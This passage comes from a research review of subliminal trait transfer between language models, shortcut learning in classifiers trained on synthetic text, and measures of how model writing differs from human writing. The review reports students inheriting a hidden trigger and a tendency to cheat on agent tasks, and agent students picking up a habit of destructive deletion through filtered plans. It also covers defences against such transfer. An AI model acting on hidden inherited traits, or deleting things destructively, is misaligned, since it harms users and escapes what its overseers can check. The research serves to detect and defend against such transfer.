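where the average runs over whatever inputs the student trains on. The overlap between the two movements is

Δ_T · Δ_S = α E[‖J(x)Δ_T‖²] ≥ 0

because a square cannot be negative. To first order, the student's step therefore changes the teacher's loss by

∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(1/ε) Δ_T · Δ_S ≤ 0

So for any inputs, a small enough imitation step cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's loss. The step moves the student closer if the teacher's training changed its outputs on those inputs at all. The proof needs a shared starting point because the same J(x) has to describe both models.

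Real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps, and J(x) changes as it proceeds. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees the direction of only the first update. A teacher that has moved further from the starting point gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) offers evidence from the digit experiment that imitation can keep moving the student in a helpful direction over many steps.

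The theorem also sets no minimum size for the effect, so it cannot be used to predict which traits will become noticeable. And it assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl experiment used a system prompt, which leaves them unchanged. Explaining that result with the theorem requires showing how a prompt can act like a change in weights.

### A direction in the activations

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an account. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations can shift the model's behaviour. The researchers estimated the teacher's vector from the average difference between its activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt. They estimated the student's vector from the average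 change that fine-tuning made to its activations.

During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. For students trained on ordinary number lists, the cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

The researchers then removed the vector from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, and almost none of the preference transferred, even though the system prompt was still there. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, the preference did transfer through the numbers. They also undid the change along the learned direction in the trained student, which removed more than half of the effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a vector placed directly in a teacher reappeared in its student, though the strength of transfer varied between training runs.

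On this account, a prompt acts roughly like a constant shift in activations, and fine-tuning can build the same shift into the student's weights. The shift makes the model favour cats and also changes which numbers it picks, in a way that depends on its internal layout. Another model has a different layout, so it does not learn the same shift by imitating the numbers. Consistent with this, steering an OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

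The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more strongly an animal's vector steered Qwen2.5-7B, the better the preference for that animal tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not steer the model at all, and none of these preferences transferred. But Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs to the same model by changing the training settings, so a failure in one set-up does not show that a trait cannot transfer.

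### The training settings

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) goes further by calling the effect an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagree. They trained students on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, either training all the weights or using LoRA updates of different ranks. The rank is the number of directions in which an update can change each weight matrix. With 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the preference transferred strongly at every rank they tested and with all weights trained.

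Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples. Penalising large changes to the weights strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that all these conditions favour simple solutions, and that learning a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of number lists.

Their figures are closer to the most transfer possible than to a typical amount, because they chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer in each case. When they instead chose it by how well the student predicted new number lists, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transfer of more complex traits (letter-counting ability, a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat on agent tasks), but the results depended heavily on the exact set-up.

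### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a model could pass on a preference by paraphrasing ordinary prose without changing its meaning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals. GPT-4.1 nano, prompted to love a particular animal, paraphrased them, and a judge model discarded unfaithful paraphrases. The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases, and a control copy on paraphrases that GPT-4.1 nano had written without the prompt.

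The researchers repeated the experiment for dolphins and eagles with sentences that insulted the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how many percentage points more often students chose the animal than the control did.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
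| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

The insults did not block the transfer, but they may have had little influence on the student. The control student, which learned from neutral paraphrases of the dolphin insults, liked dolphins about as much after training (34.4%) as before (31.8%), so learning to paraphrase an opinion evidently does not teach a model to hold it. Requiring the student to express the negative opinion as its own would be a harder test.

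A second judge found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in at most 0.3% of accepted paraphrases. No human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, so subtle differences in meaning could remain. The teacher wrote these paraphrases, whereas a different model wrote the caveman versions that removed most of the effect on students' names.

### Transfer between model families

*Phantom Transfer* reports much stronger transfer between unrelated models. The researchers instructed teacher models to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to be concise, then had them answer everyday prompts from Alpaca. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target. A judge model that was given the target then rated each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer that showed detectable favour.

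The preference still transferred in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. After training on answers from Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B named Ronald Reagan in 74% of answers to questions about its favourite, and Qwen3-14B did so in 96%. For Catholicism, the figures were 40% and 12%. Students trained on answers from a teacher with no such instruction never named either target. Paraphrasing every answer with another model did not reliably prevent the transfer.

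These answers were ordinary prose, so the filters may have missed associated words. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, raised this objection with the example of London, which people associate with rain and fish and chips. An answer can mention these without praising Britain. Two details in *Phantom Transfer* fit the objection. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for associations, produced stronger transfer, and a classifier trained to match single answers to one of four targets or to none was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

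Feng and colleagues tested the objection. They listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about one in 200 filtered answers contained such a word. In a sample of the answers, a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of those with a listed word but only 2% of the others. They then made a new dataset with the same teacher and used Gemini as the filter. With rank-1 LoRA, students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single run, but it suggests that meaning missed by the original filter accounts for a good part of the effect.

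Such associations would also explain why the preference transfers between model families, since any model trained on human text has learned to associate reverence with religion. Phantom transfer may therefore work differently from transfer through number lists. A similar mechanism may explain the Gemini traits, which passed between models with different starting points.

### Banning the characters that carry a trait

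If a trait shows up as an excess of certain characters, a developer might try to ban those characters. Kim and Choi (2026) found in *A balloon effect* that the excess usually moved elsewhere. They gave two models system prompts with 16 traits, mostly a love of some animal or an emotion, and asked for lists in six formats without words. They then identified the character that each teacher overused most compared with a neutral teacher, banned it, and generated the lists again.

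A teacher model that loved slugs used 8 too often as the second digit. When 8 was banned in that position, the model overused 3 as the third digit, and when that was banned too, it overused 8 as the third digit. Of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, 131 initially had an overused character, and in 102 of those, banning it led to overuse of another. This never happened in 24 runs with neutral prompts.

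Broader bans made the trait more obvious. When Kim and Choi banned all digits, a teacher with a preference for snails wrote "Snail" repeatedly. When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote words like "snill" and "snoo". By contrast, teachers that acquired their preference through fine-tuning showed no overused characters in the ordinary lists.

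Banning characters can weaken the transfer of a trait even when most of the visible difference in the data remains, so that difference is a poor guide to what a student will learn. The broadest ban left two teachers' character frequencies 81% as different as before but cut the transfer to students to a quarter of its original strength. Kim and Choi also traced the trait to a small circuit inside the teacher. Overriding that circuit while the teacher wrote ordinary numbers halved the transfer, but overriding the same number of random components had no detectable effect. A developer would need access to the teacher's internals to do this.

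### A deletion habit in filtered plans

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a trait with more serious consequences. They created a teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or used a word like "delete", "clean" or "discard", and trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the rest.

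The student faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose a destructive action or a milder one. It had to commit to a plan immediately in one test, while in the other it could investigate first and its actions took effect in a simulated environment.

| Model | Destructive first, immediate plan | Destructive first, after investigating | Episodes ending in destruction |
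|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Some of the increase in the first test came from the terseness of the training plans, which taught even the control students to act at once. When the models could investigate first, most of that effect disappeared, but the deletion habit remained. Results varied widely between training runs. The deleting teacher's three students chose a destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of immediate plans.

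The filtered plans looked harmless, but a classifier using only word counts separated them perfectly from the untrained model's plans for the same tasks, with an AUC of 1.000. The teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the untrained model, and always opened with a command. This style cannot explain the deletion habit, because the control teachers wrote the same way. The filtered plans were harder to tell apart from those of the teacher trained on reversible actions, but phrasing alone still gave an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88.

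Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the habit. The deleting teacher chose slightly more cautious tools on the safe tasks than the control did, so copying its visible choices should have made the student more careful. The filter may have left a clue by changing the mix of tasks in the training data, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls'. However, the habit also transferred in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

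### Ten generations of students

All of these experiments stop after one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten successive students. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had it write number lists. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on the previous model's lists, which contained no words.

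The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. After the first student, each generation kept about 90% of the previous rate on average (0.556 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.21). If each had kept only 55.6%, as the first student did, the tenth would have mentioned owls in about 0.3% of answers (0.556¹⁰ ≈ 0.003).

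These rates come from three chains. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because more of their answers passed the numbers-only filter. Another teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its data, and its chain did not pass on the preference. The decay might be faster with a typical teacher.

A student could also have the preference without showing it. When Vo and colleagues tested the tenth students without the usual system prompt, none of them mentioned owls, but their activations had still shifted towards those of the owl-loving teachers on every prompt. Adding one student's shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. Finding no sign of a trait under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the student did not inherit it.

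### Holding the student back early

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent the transfer with a method they call liminal training. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when the student's predictions move away from those of the base model, B:

loss = −log S(y | x) + λ KL(B‖S)

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first of three epochs and then falls steadily to zero.

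If λ stayed constant, the best student would predict a weighted average of the teacher and base model, (T + λB) / (1 + λ), ignoring some scaling that the researchers also used. With λ = 1, if the teacher began 14% of its numbers with a 7 and the base model 10%, this student would do so 12% of the time. As λ falls to zero, the target moves back to the teacher's 14%. The method can therefore protect the final student only if the path taken early in training affects whether it picks up the trait. In the experiments, a penalty applied early in training worked better than one applied late, which supports this explanation.

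The table shows the average change in percentage points across five models. The trait is the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal, and GSM8K measures what the students were meant to learn from the teacher's reasoning.

| Training | Trait, number lists | Trait, reasoning | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, neutral teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Ordinary, animal-loving teacher | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
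| Liminal, animal-loving teacher | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

Accuracy was on average less than one point lower than with ordinary training, but Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less. The protection was also incomplete. In Gemma-3-4B, where the reasoning data had the strongest effect, the trait rose by 4.1 points, compared with 13.3 under ordinary training.

This success is hard to reconcile with the finding by Feng and colleagues that penalties strengthen transfer. A penalty on the weights limits only the size of the change, which may favour a simple change such as a new preference, whereas liminal training penalises departures from the base model on the teacher's own text, where the hidden signal is. But Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty increased transfer when students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They did not test liminal training, and they adjusted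 the learning rate for each setting to maximise transfer. It is unclear whether liminal training would still prevent transfer if its learning rate were adjusted in the same way.

A developer may also want to know what the hidden trait is. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, fine-tuned copies of one model on several different tasks, using data from the same teacher. Skills vary from task to task, so the researchers looked for the weight change that was most consistent across the copies. Amplifying it made the model bring up the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of accuracy. The method always finds some consistent change, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to amplify the change and judge what it does.

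## Writing style as a shortcut in classifiers trained on synthetic text

The student models in the earlier sections wrote text, so they could reproduce a teacher's style. A classifier only assigns labels, but if a language model wrote its training examples, the classifier can learn to treat that model's style as a clue to the label. That clue is useless when the classifier has to label messages written by people.

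In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) found a case of this shortcut in intent classification, the task of identifying what a user is asking for. For example, a travel chatbot must distinguish a request for a refund from one for a later flight.

### Two synthetic classes among human ones

The researchers wanted to train intent classifiers without messages labelled by people. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a definition of each intent and had it write conversations between a user and a chatbot. Another language model checked the labels. Nineteen of the intents came from SGD, a public collection of task-oriented conversations, and 11 came from EIC, private data from a real trip-planning service. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and DistilRoBERTa, as the classifiers.

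Synthetic messages at first looked like a usable substitute for human messages in training. When trained on synthetic messages and tested on human ones, Llama reached 76.5% accuracy on EIC and 81.7% on SGD, compared with 84.3% and 87.5% when trained on human messages. DistilRoBERTa's accuracy dropped more, by about 12 points on EIC and 10 on SGD.

The researchers then compared a condition in which every intent had synthetic training messages with one in which only two intents did and the rest had the same number of human messages. The average F1 score for those two intents fell from 0.84 in the first condition to 0.38 in the second, although their training messages were synthetic in both.

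F1 combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of messages that should get a label and do). If precision was perfect, an F1 of 0.38 means recall was 0.38 / (2 − 0.38), or about 23%, so the classifier missed roughly three-quarters of the messages about these intents.

The paper reports this result in a single paragraph and doesn't name the intents, the dataset or the classifier, so it is hard to say how typical the drop is. It is also not entirely clear whether the test messages were written by humans, as they were in the main experiments. If they were synthetic, the shortcut would have lowered precision instead, by leading the classifier to assign messages about every intent to the two synthetic classes.

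The mixed condition is realistic. A company that adds a feature to an existing chatbot has plenty of human messages about the old features but none about the new one, so it may be tempted to fill the gap with synthetic text.

### How the shortcut wins

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term "shortcut learning" for cases in which a model relies on a clue that works on its training data but fails elsewhere. Suppose a classifier must separate requests to cancel a booking from requests to change one. A language model wrote all 1,000 training messages about cancelling, in polished sentences such as "I would like to cancel my reservation, please." People wrote all 1,000 training messages about changing, such as "need to move my flight 2 friday". People also wrote the test messages of both kinds, none of them in the model's style.

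| Rule the classifier could learn | Training accuracy | Human cancellations recognised | Human changes recognised | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished means cancel, anything else means change | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Judge by the meaning | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The rule based on style is better in training because a few messages are unclear in meaning but none is unclear in style. Training also tends to find it first:

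1. At the start, the classifier gives each label a probability of 50%. The usual loss pushes the classifier's score for the correct label up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives that label. The push is therefore 0.5, and it strengthens clues from both style and meaning.
2. The polished style is much the same in every synthetic message, while people and models can express a meaning in many ways. The classifier learns the style faster.
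3. Once style alone brings p to 99.3%, the push is only 0.007, about 71 times weaker than at the start. Little is left to teach the classifier about meaning.
4. A person then asks to cancel. The message is not polished, so the classifier labels it as a change.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses the third step and proves, for a simplified network with two features, that making one feature stronger can reduce what the network learns about the other. In one experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), a network used only one simple feature, even though each of 249 complex features also predicted the label perfectly. Randomising the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and randomising all the others had no effect.

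If the language model had written both kinds of message, style would not have helped the classifier tell them apart, and training would have kept pushing it to use their meaning. This would explain why the classifier did well on the two intents in the all-synthetic condition.

More data does not necessarily help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that larger datasets can rule out trivial shortcuts, but this happens only if the shortcut fails on some of the added examples. In the invented example, the shortcut never fails, however many messages the developer adds from the same two sources.

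### Fake news and give-away words

An earlier study shows the shortcut working in the other direction. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on real news written by people and fake news written by people and by ChatGPT, so all the model-written text in the training data was fake. On one dataset, the ten detectors caught 98% to nearly 100% of ChatGPT's fake news but only 56% to 78% of the fake news written by people.

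The detectors also did much worse on real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased than on the originals, which suggests that they were responding to style rather than to any weakness in ChatGPT's fakes. When the researchers added paraphrased real articles to the training data, style no longer predicted the label and the bias shrank. A developer with a mixed intent dataset could try adding model-written messages to the human-written classes too.

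Shortcuts can remain even when every class is synthetic, because a model may write each class in a recognisable style. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, studied datasets for natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They gave three language models the instructions that crowd workers had followed to write the second sentences of a well-known dataset. They then trained classifiers on the second sentences alone, which should make the task nearly impossible.

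These classifiers reached 86–96% accuracy on the model-written datasets and 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4 often wrote contradictions in which someone was swimming in a pool. The word "swimming" appeared 16,281 times in the training set GPT-4 wrote, and 92% of those uses were in contradictions. Ten well-chosen words were enough for over 60% accuracy on each model's text. Human writers also leave such clues, including "sleeping" and "nobody" in contradictions, but the models repeated theirs far more.

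### Varying the style

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tried two ways to make synthetic messages less uniform. The first was to tell GPT-4.1-mini how the imaginary user writes, for example in short keywords, in slang or in aggressive demands. The second was to have another model rewrite the finished messages. They trained two rewriters for this by having a language model restate real users' messages in its own style, then teaching the rewriters to reverse the change. Univ learned a general human style, while Exam also saw earlier messages from a particular user and imitated them.

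The table shows accuracy on human messages after training on 1,000 synthetic conversations of each kind. The rewriters here are versions of T5.

| Synthetic training messages | Llama, EIC | Llama, SGD | DistilRoBERTa, EIC | DistilRoBERTa, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style or topic specified | 66.0% | 74.8% | 63.4% | 79.5% |
| Varied topics | 71.5% | 76.6% | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| Varied styles | 75.1% | 78.1% | 66.2% | 81.3% |
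| Varied topics and styles | 72.2% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 78.5% |
| Rewritten by Univ | 70.7% | 75.1% | 60.4% | 80.4% |
| Rewritten by Exam | 69.0% | 79.0% | 63.0% | 80.9% |

Asking for varied styles from the start helped in all four cases, by 2 to 9 points. Varied topics helped Llama but hurt DistilRoBERTa. Rewriting helped Llama by up to 4.7 points but lowered DistilRoBERTa's accuracy on EIC.

Rewriting also damaged some labels. Univ changed the intended meaning of 7.41% of messages, according to a language model acting as judge. This figure is rough because such judges make many mistakes. The best of the three the researchers tested scored an F1 of only 0.64 on human messages from EIC.

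Messages that sounded more human were not always better training data. On EIC, Exam's rewrites shared more word sequences with real users' messages than Univ's did, but they were slightly worse training data for Llama. A third rewriter, trained on a public dataset of small edits such as changes of tense, produced the best training data of the three, giving Llama 73.6% accuracy on EIC.

The researchers say that varying the styles prevented shortcuts, but they give no figures for the two-class test with varied styles. The gains could also have come from training messages that covered more of the ways real users write.

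### Comparing with the same amount of human text

Held-out synthetic messages would not have revealed the problem in the invented example, because the polished style would still have given away every cancellation. A fair test has three steps:

1. Train one classifier on synthetic text and an identical one on the same number of human texts.
2. Test both on human texts that neither has seen.
3. Repeat with different random seeds and compare the average scores.

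Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did this for ten tasks in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, using GPT-3.5 to generate the text. The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers on five of those tasks.

| Task | Trained on human text | Trained on synthetic text | Synthetic text, generator shown human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.6% |
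| Spam messages | 98.8% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 61.7% | 87.0% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 90.3% | 51.2% | 64.8% |
| Irony in tweets | 73.9% | 63.6% | 81.9% |

The gap was small for tasks that crowd workers considered objective and usually large for subjective ones, where the synthetic text was also less varied than the human text. Irony detection was an exception, since classifiers trained on synthetic text based on human examples did better than those trained on human text. The figures come from GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, so the procedure is of more lasting interest.

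Comparisons of human and synthetic training text should use equal amounts of each, because the gap in classifier performance depends on the amount. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 11 languages, with Llama-3 70B as the generator. Up to about 100 examples, fine-tuning on either worked about equally well. After that, more human examples kept improving the classifier, while more synthetic ones added little. With 400 examples, classifiers trained on human text scored up to 10 points higher in languages with little or moderate training data, and up to 5 points higher in English and German.

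Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used different numbers of synthetic and human messages in their main comparison. After filtering, they had about eight times as many synthetic messages as human ones for EIC, but less than a third as many for SGD. Their percentages therefore show what a developer could achieve with each dataset, but not how useful a single synthetic message is.

Even a matched comparison can unfairly favour human text if the human training and test examples come from the same source and share its quirks. Results from Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, suggest how much this can matter. They used six open models and four prompts to generate 24 synthetic datasets of film reviews, each the size of the human one, and trained classifiers to rate reviews on a five-point scale. On human film reviews, classifiers trained on human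 text scored an average of 20 points higher than those trained on synthetic text. On Yelp reviews, which came from a different source than either training set, the gap was 13 points.

### How a classifier learns each example

Lago and colleagues mainly wanted to know what makes synthetic examples different as training data. They used a method from *Dataset Cartography* (2020), which follows each example through training and records the probability p that the classifier gives to its correct label. After T rounds of training, each example has three scores:

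- confidence, the average of p over the T rounds
- variability, the standard deviation of p over the rounds
- correctness, the share of rounds in which the correct label was the classifier's first choice

Three invented examples with two possible labels show how the scores work:

| p in five successive rounds | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 100% | Easy |
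| 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 60% | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0% | Hard |

In human datasets, *Dataset Cartography* found that ambiguous examples were useful for high performance and that hard ones often had the wrong label.

These scores can reveal problems that measures computed on the text alone (covered in the next section) would miss, because a shortcut is a relationship between style and label. Shuffling all the labels in a dataset would leave its vocabulary, sentence lengths and variety unchanged, but a classifier would learn the examples very differently.

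Most of the synthetic datasets for rating film reviews and recognising emotions in tweets were easier to learn than the human-written ones. The emotion data from Gemma 3 27B, the largest generator, had no hard examples. That may mean fewer labelling mistakes, or that the model left out the unusual cases that people write. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect, even when the prompt asked for ambiguous examples.

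The result was the opposite for grammar. When the models wrote sentences and marked how the words depended on one another, almost none of the data was easy for the classifier, probably because the annotations were poor. Parsers trained on this data scored at most 36.2% on the main test set of human sentences, compared with 93.2% after training on human data.

When Lago and colleagues switched to another type of classifier, some of the synthetic film reviews became easier to learn and others harder. The human reviews did not change in this way. They suggest that synthetic text may contain patterns that suit particular classifiers.

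The scores show which examples are easy but not why. In a dataset like the mixed intent dataset, a developer might see the synthetic classes become easy long before the human ones and suspect a shortcut, but clear writing could also make examples easy. Lago and colleagues did not test such a mixture.

A classifier trained on only the easiest third of the human-written examples, those with the highest confidence, performed well. Selecting synthetic examples the same way generally gave weak results, while choosing the third with the highest correctness tended to work better.

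## Measuring the distance from human writing

Testing a classifier on human text, as in the previous section, shows whether synthetic text can replace human text in training, but not how the two differ. To find the differences, researchers compare the texts directly. They count grammatical features, measure the distance between whole collections, measure the variety within each collection, or check how much of the range of human writing a model covers. These measures alone cannot show whether a student model got its habits from its teacher. For that, researchers need to compare the student with a second one trained on human answers to the same prompts.

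### Rates of grammatical features

The easiest measure to interpret is a feature's rate, usually how often it appears per 1,000 words. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a list of 67 features of English grammar and vocabulary that researchers still use, partly because a program can count all of them. One is the present participle clause, as in "Checking the lock, she stepped outside." Another is the nominalisation, a noun formed from a verb or adjective, such as "development" or "happiness".

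Some features are much more common than others, so researchers often divide the difference in rates by the normal variation among human texts:

z = (model's average rate − human average rate) / standard deviation among human texts

If human texts average 2 participle clauses per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 2, a model that averages 6 is two standard deviations above the human average.

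In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Brown and colleagues gave six language models 500 words of human text and had them write the next 500. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the models trained as assistants used present participle clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often. A Llama base model was much closer to human rates, which suggests that assistant training causes much of the difference.

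A passage of human text also shows the model which style to continue. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, removed this cue by only describing the situation. For example, they gave the model a paper's title and abstract and asked for its introduction. They tested seven open models in five genres: spoken conversation, academic introductions, wikiHow instructions, short stories and BBC news. All the human texts predated ChatGPT's release.

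Every model used longer words than people did in every genre. Every model also used more present participle clauses and nominalisations, except for the two Qwen models when they wrote stories. Other habits depended on the genre. In invented conversations, all the models overused phrases like "the person to whom I spoke", which few people say aloud. The models used ordinary nouns more often than people did in conversations, stories and instructions, but less often in academic writing.

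Average rates can hide large differences. A model that puts ten participle clauses in half of its texts and none in the rest has the same average as a person who puts five in every text. A fixed list of features also misses any habit not on the list, such as using a favourite metaphor or ending with a summary.

### Distances between whole distributions

To compare more than averages, Nieth and colleagues turned each text into a list of its 67 rates, which they treated as a point in a 67-dimensional space. They then measured how far the model's points were from the human points using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For m human texts x and n model texts y, its square is

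MMD² = (1/m²) ΣΣ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) ΣΣ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) ΣΣ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where k measures the similarity of two texts:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The three terms are the average similarity among human texts, the average similarity among model texts, and twice the average similarity between the two groups. If these averages are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. With this choice of k, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so MMD can detect differences even when every feature has the same average in both distributions.

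Two samples of human text will not score exactly zero, because the formula includes each text's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and slightly raises the result. If the average similarity between different human texts is 0.6, two samples of 600 texts each have an expected MMD² of 2 × (1 − 0.6) / 600, or about 0.0013. Nieth and colleagues therefore drew many pairs of human samples of that size and measured the distance within each pair. They used the upper end of the 95% range, about 0.0025, as a noise floor. If a model's distance from human text is above this floor, its writing differs from human writing more than two human samples normally differ from each other.

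All seven models were further from human text than the noise floor in all five genres, even when they were shown up to three human examples. Qwen models were closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B was closest in academic writing and instructions. Larger models were not consistently closer. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses a similar correction, dividing each difference between model and human text by the usual variation between two consecutive passages of human text.

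MAUVE, an older measure from 2021, uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text) and sorts the embeddings into clusters. It then compares how often human and model texts fall into each cluster. The KL divergence between the two sources could be infinite if one of them had no texts in some cluster, so MAUVE compares each source with mixtures of both. It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more similar. Nieth and colleagues note that MAUVE agrees closely with human judgments but that people cannot interpret the embeddings, so a low score does not show what to change.

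In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used MMD to follow one model through its training. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories at four points and had four versions of OLMo 32B continue them: the base model, and the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and after reinforcement learning, which produced the final model. They compared the continuations with the real endings, using embeddings designed to capture style but not content.

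| Version | Distance from human style (MMD²) | Variation between stories (human = 1) | Variation, eight sentences per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 6.03 | 2.50 |
| After SFT | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Final model | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

By this measure, the base model was closest to human writing, but it did not write like a person. Its style varied so widely between stories that it overlapped with human styles as well as many others. Later training replaced this range with a single narrow style that was some distance from human writing.

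The base model's continuations averaged only 12 sentences, compared with 56 in the human endings, and short texts make variation look larger. The table's last column corrects for this by estimating each story's style from eight sentences. The base model also received only the story, while the other models received an instruction to continue it. When Li and colleagues gave the base model a similar instruction, its variation fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 in a matched comparison, so much of the apparent effect of SFT came from the prompt. The final model's variation was lower still, at 0.37. Li and colleagues also set σ separately for each comparison, so the distances in the table are only roughly comparable. Nieth and colleagues avoided this by fixing σ within each genre.

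The experiment shows when in training the style changed, but not which data changed it. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data included many answers by other models, but Li and colleagues had no version trained on human answers to compare it with.

### Variety within a collection

A simple measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs of texts in a collection. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 826 essays by people and 826 by language models on the same topics, using one type of embedding for meaning and another for style.

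| Measure | Meaning, human | Meaning, models | Style, human | Style, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between pairs | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The models' essays varied as much in meaning as the human ones, but only about a quarter as much in style. Measuring only meaning would have hidden this difference. The figures for meaning and style come from different embeddings, so each can be compared between humans and models, but not with the other.

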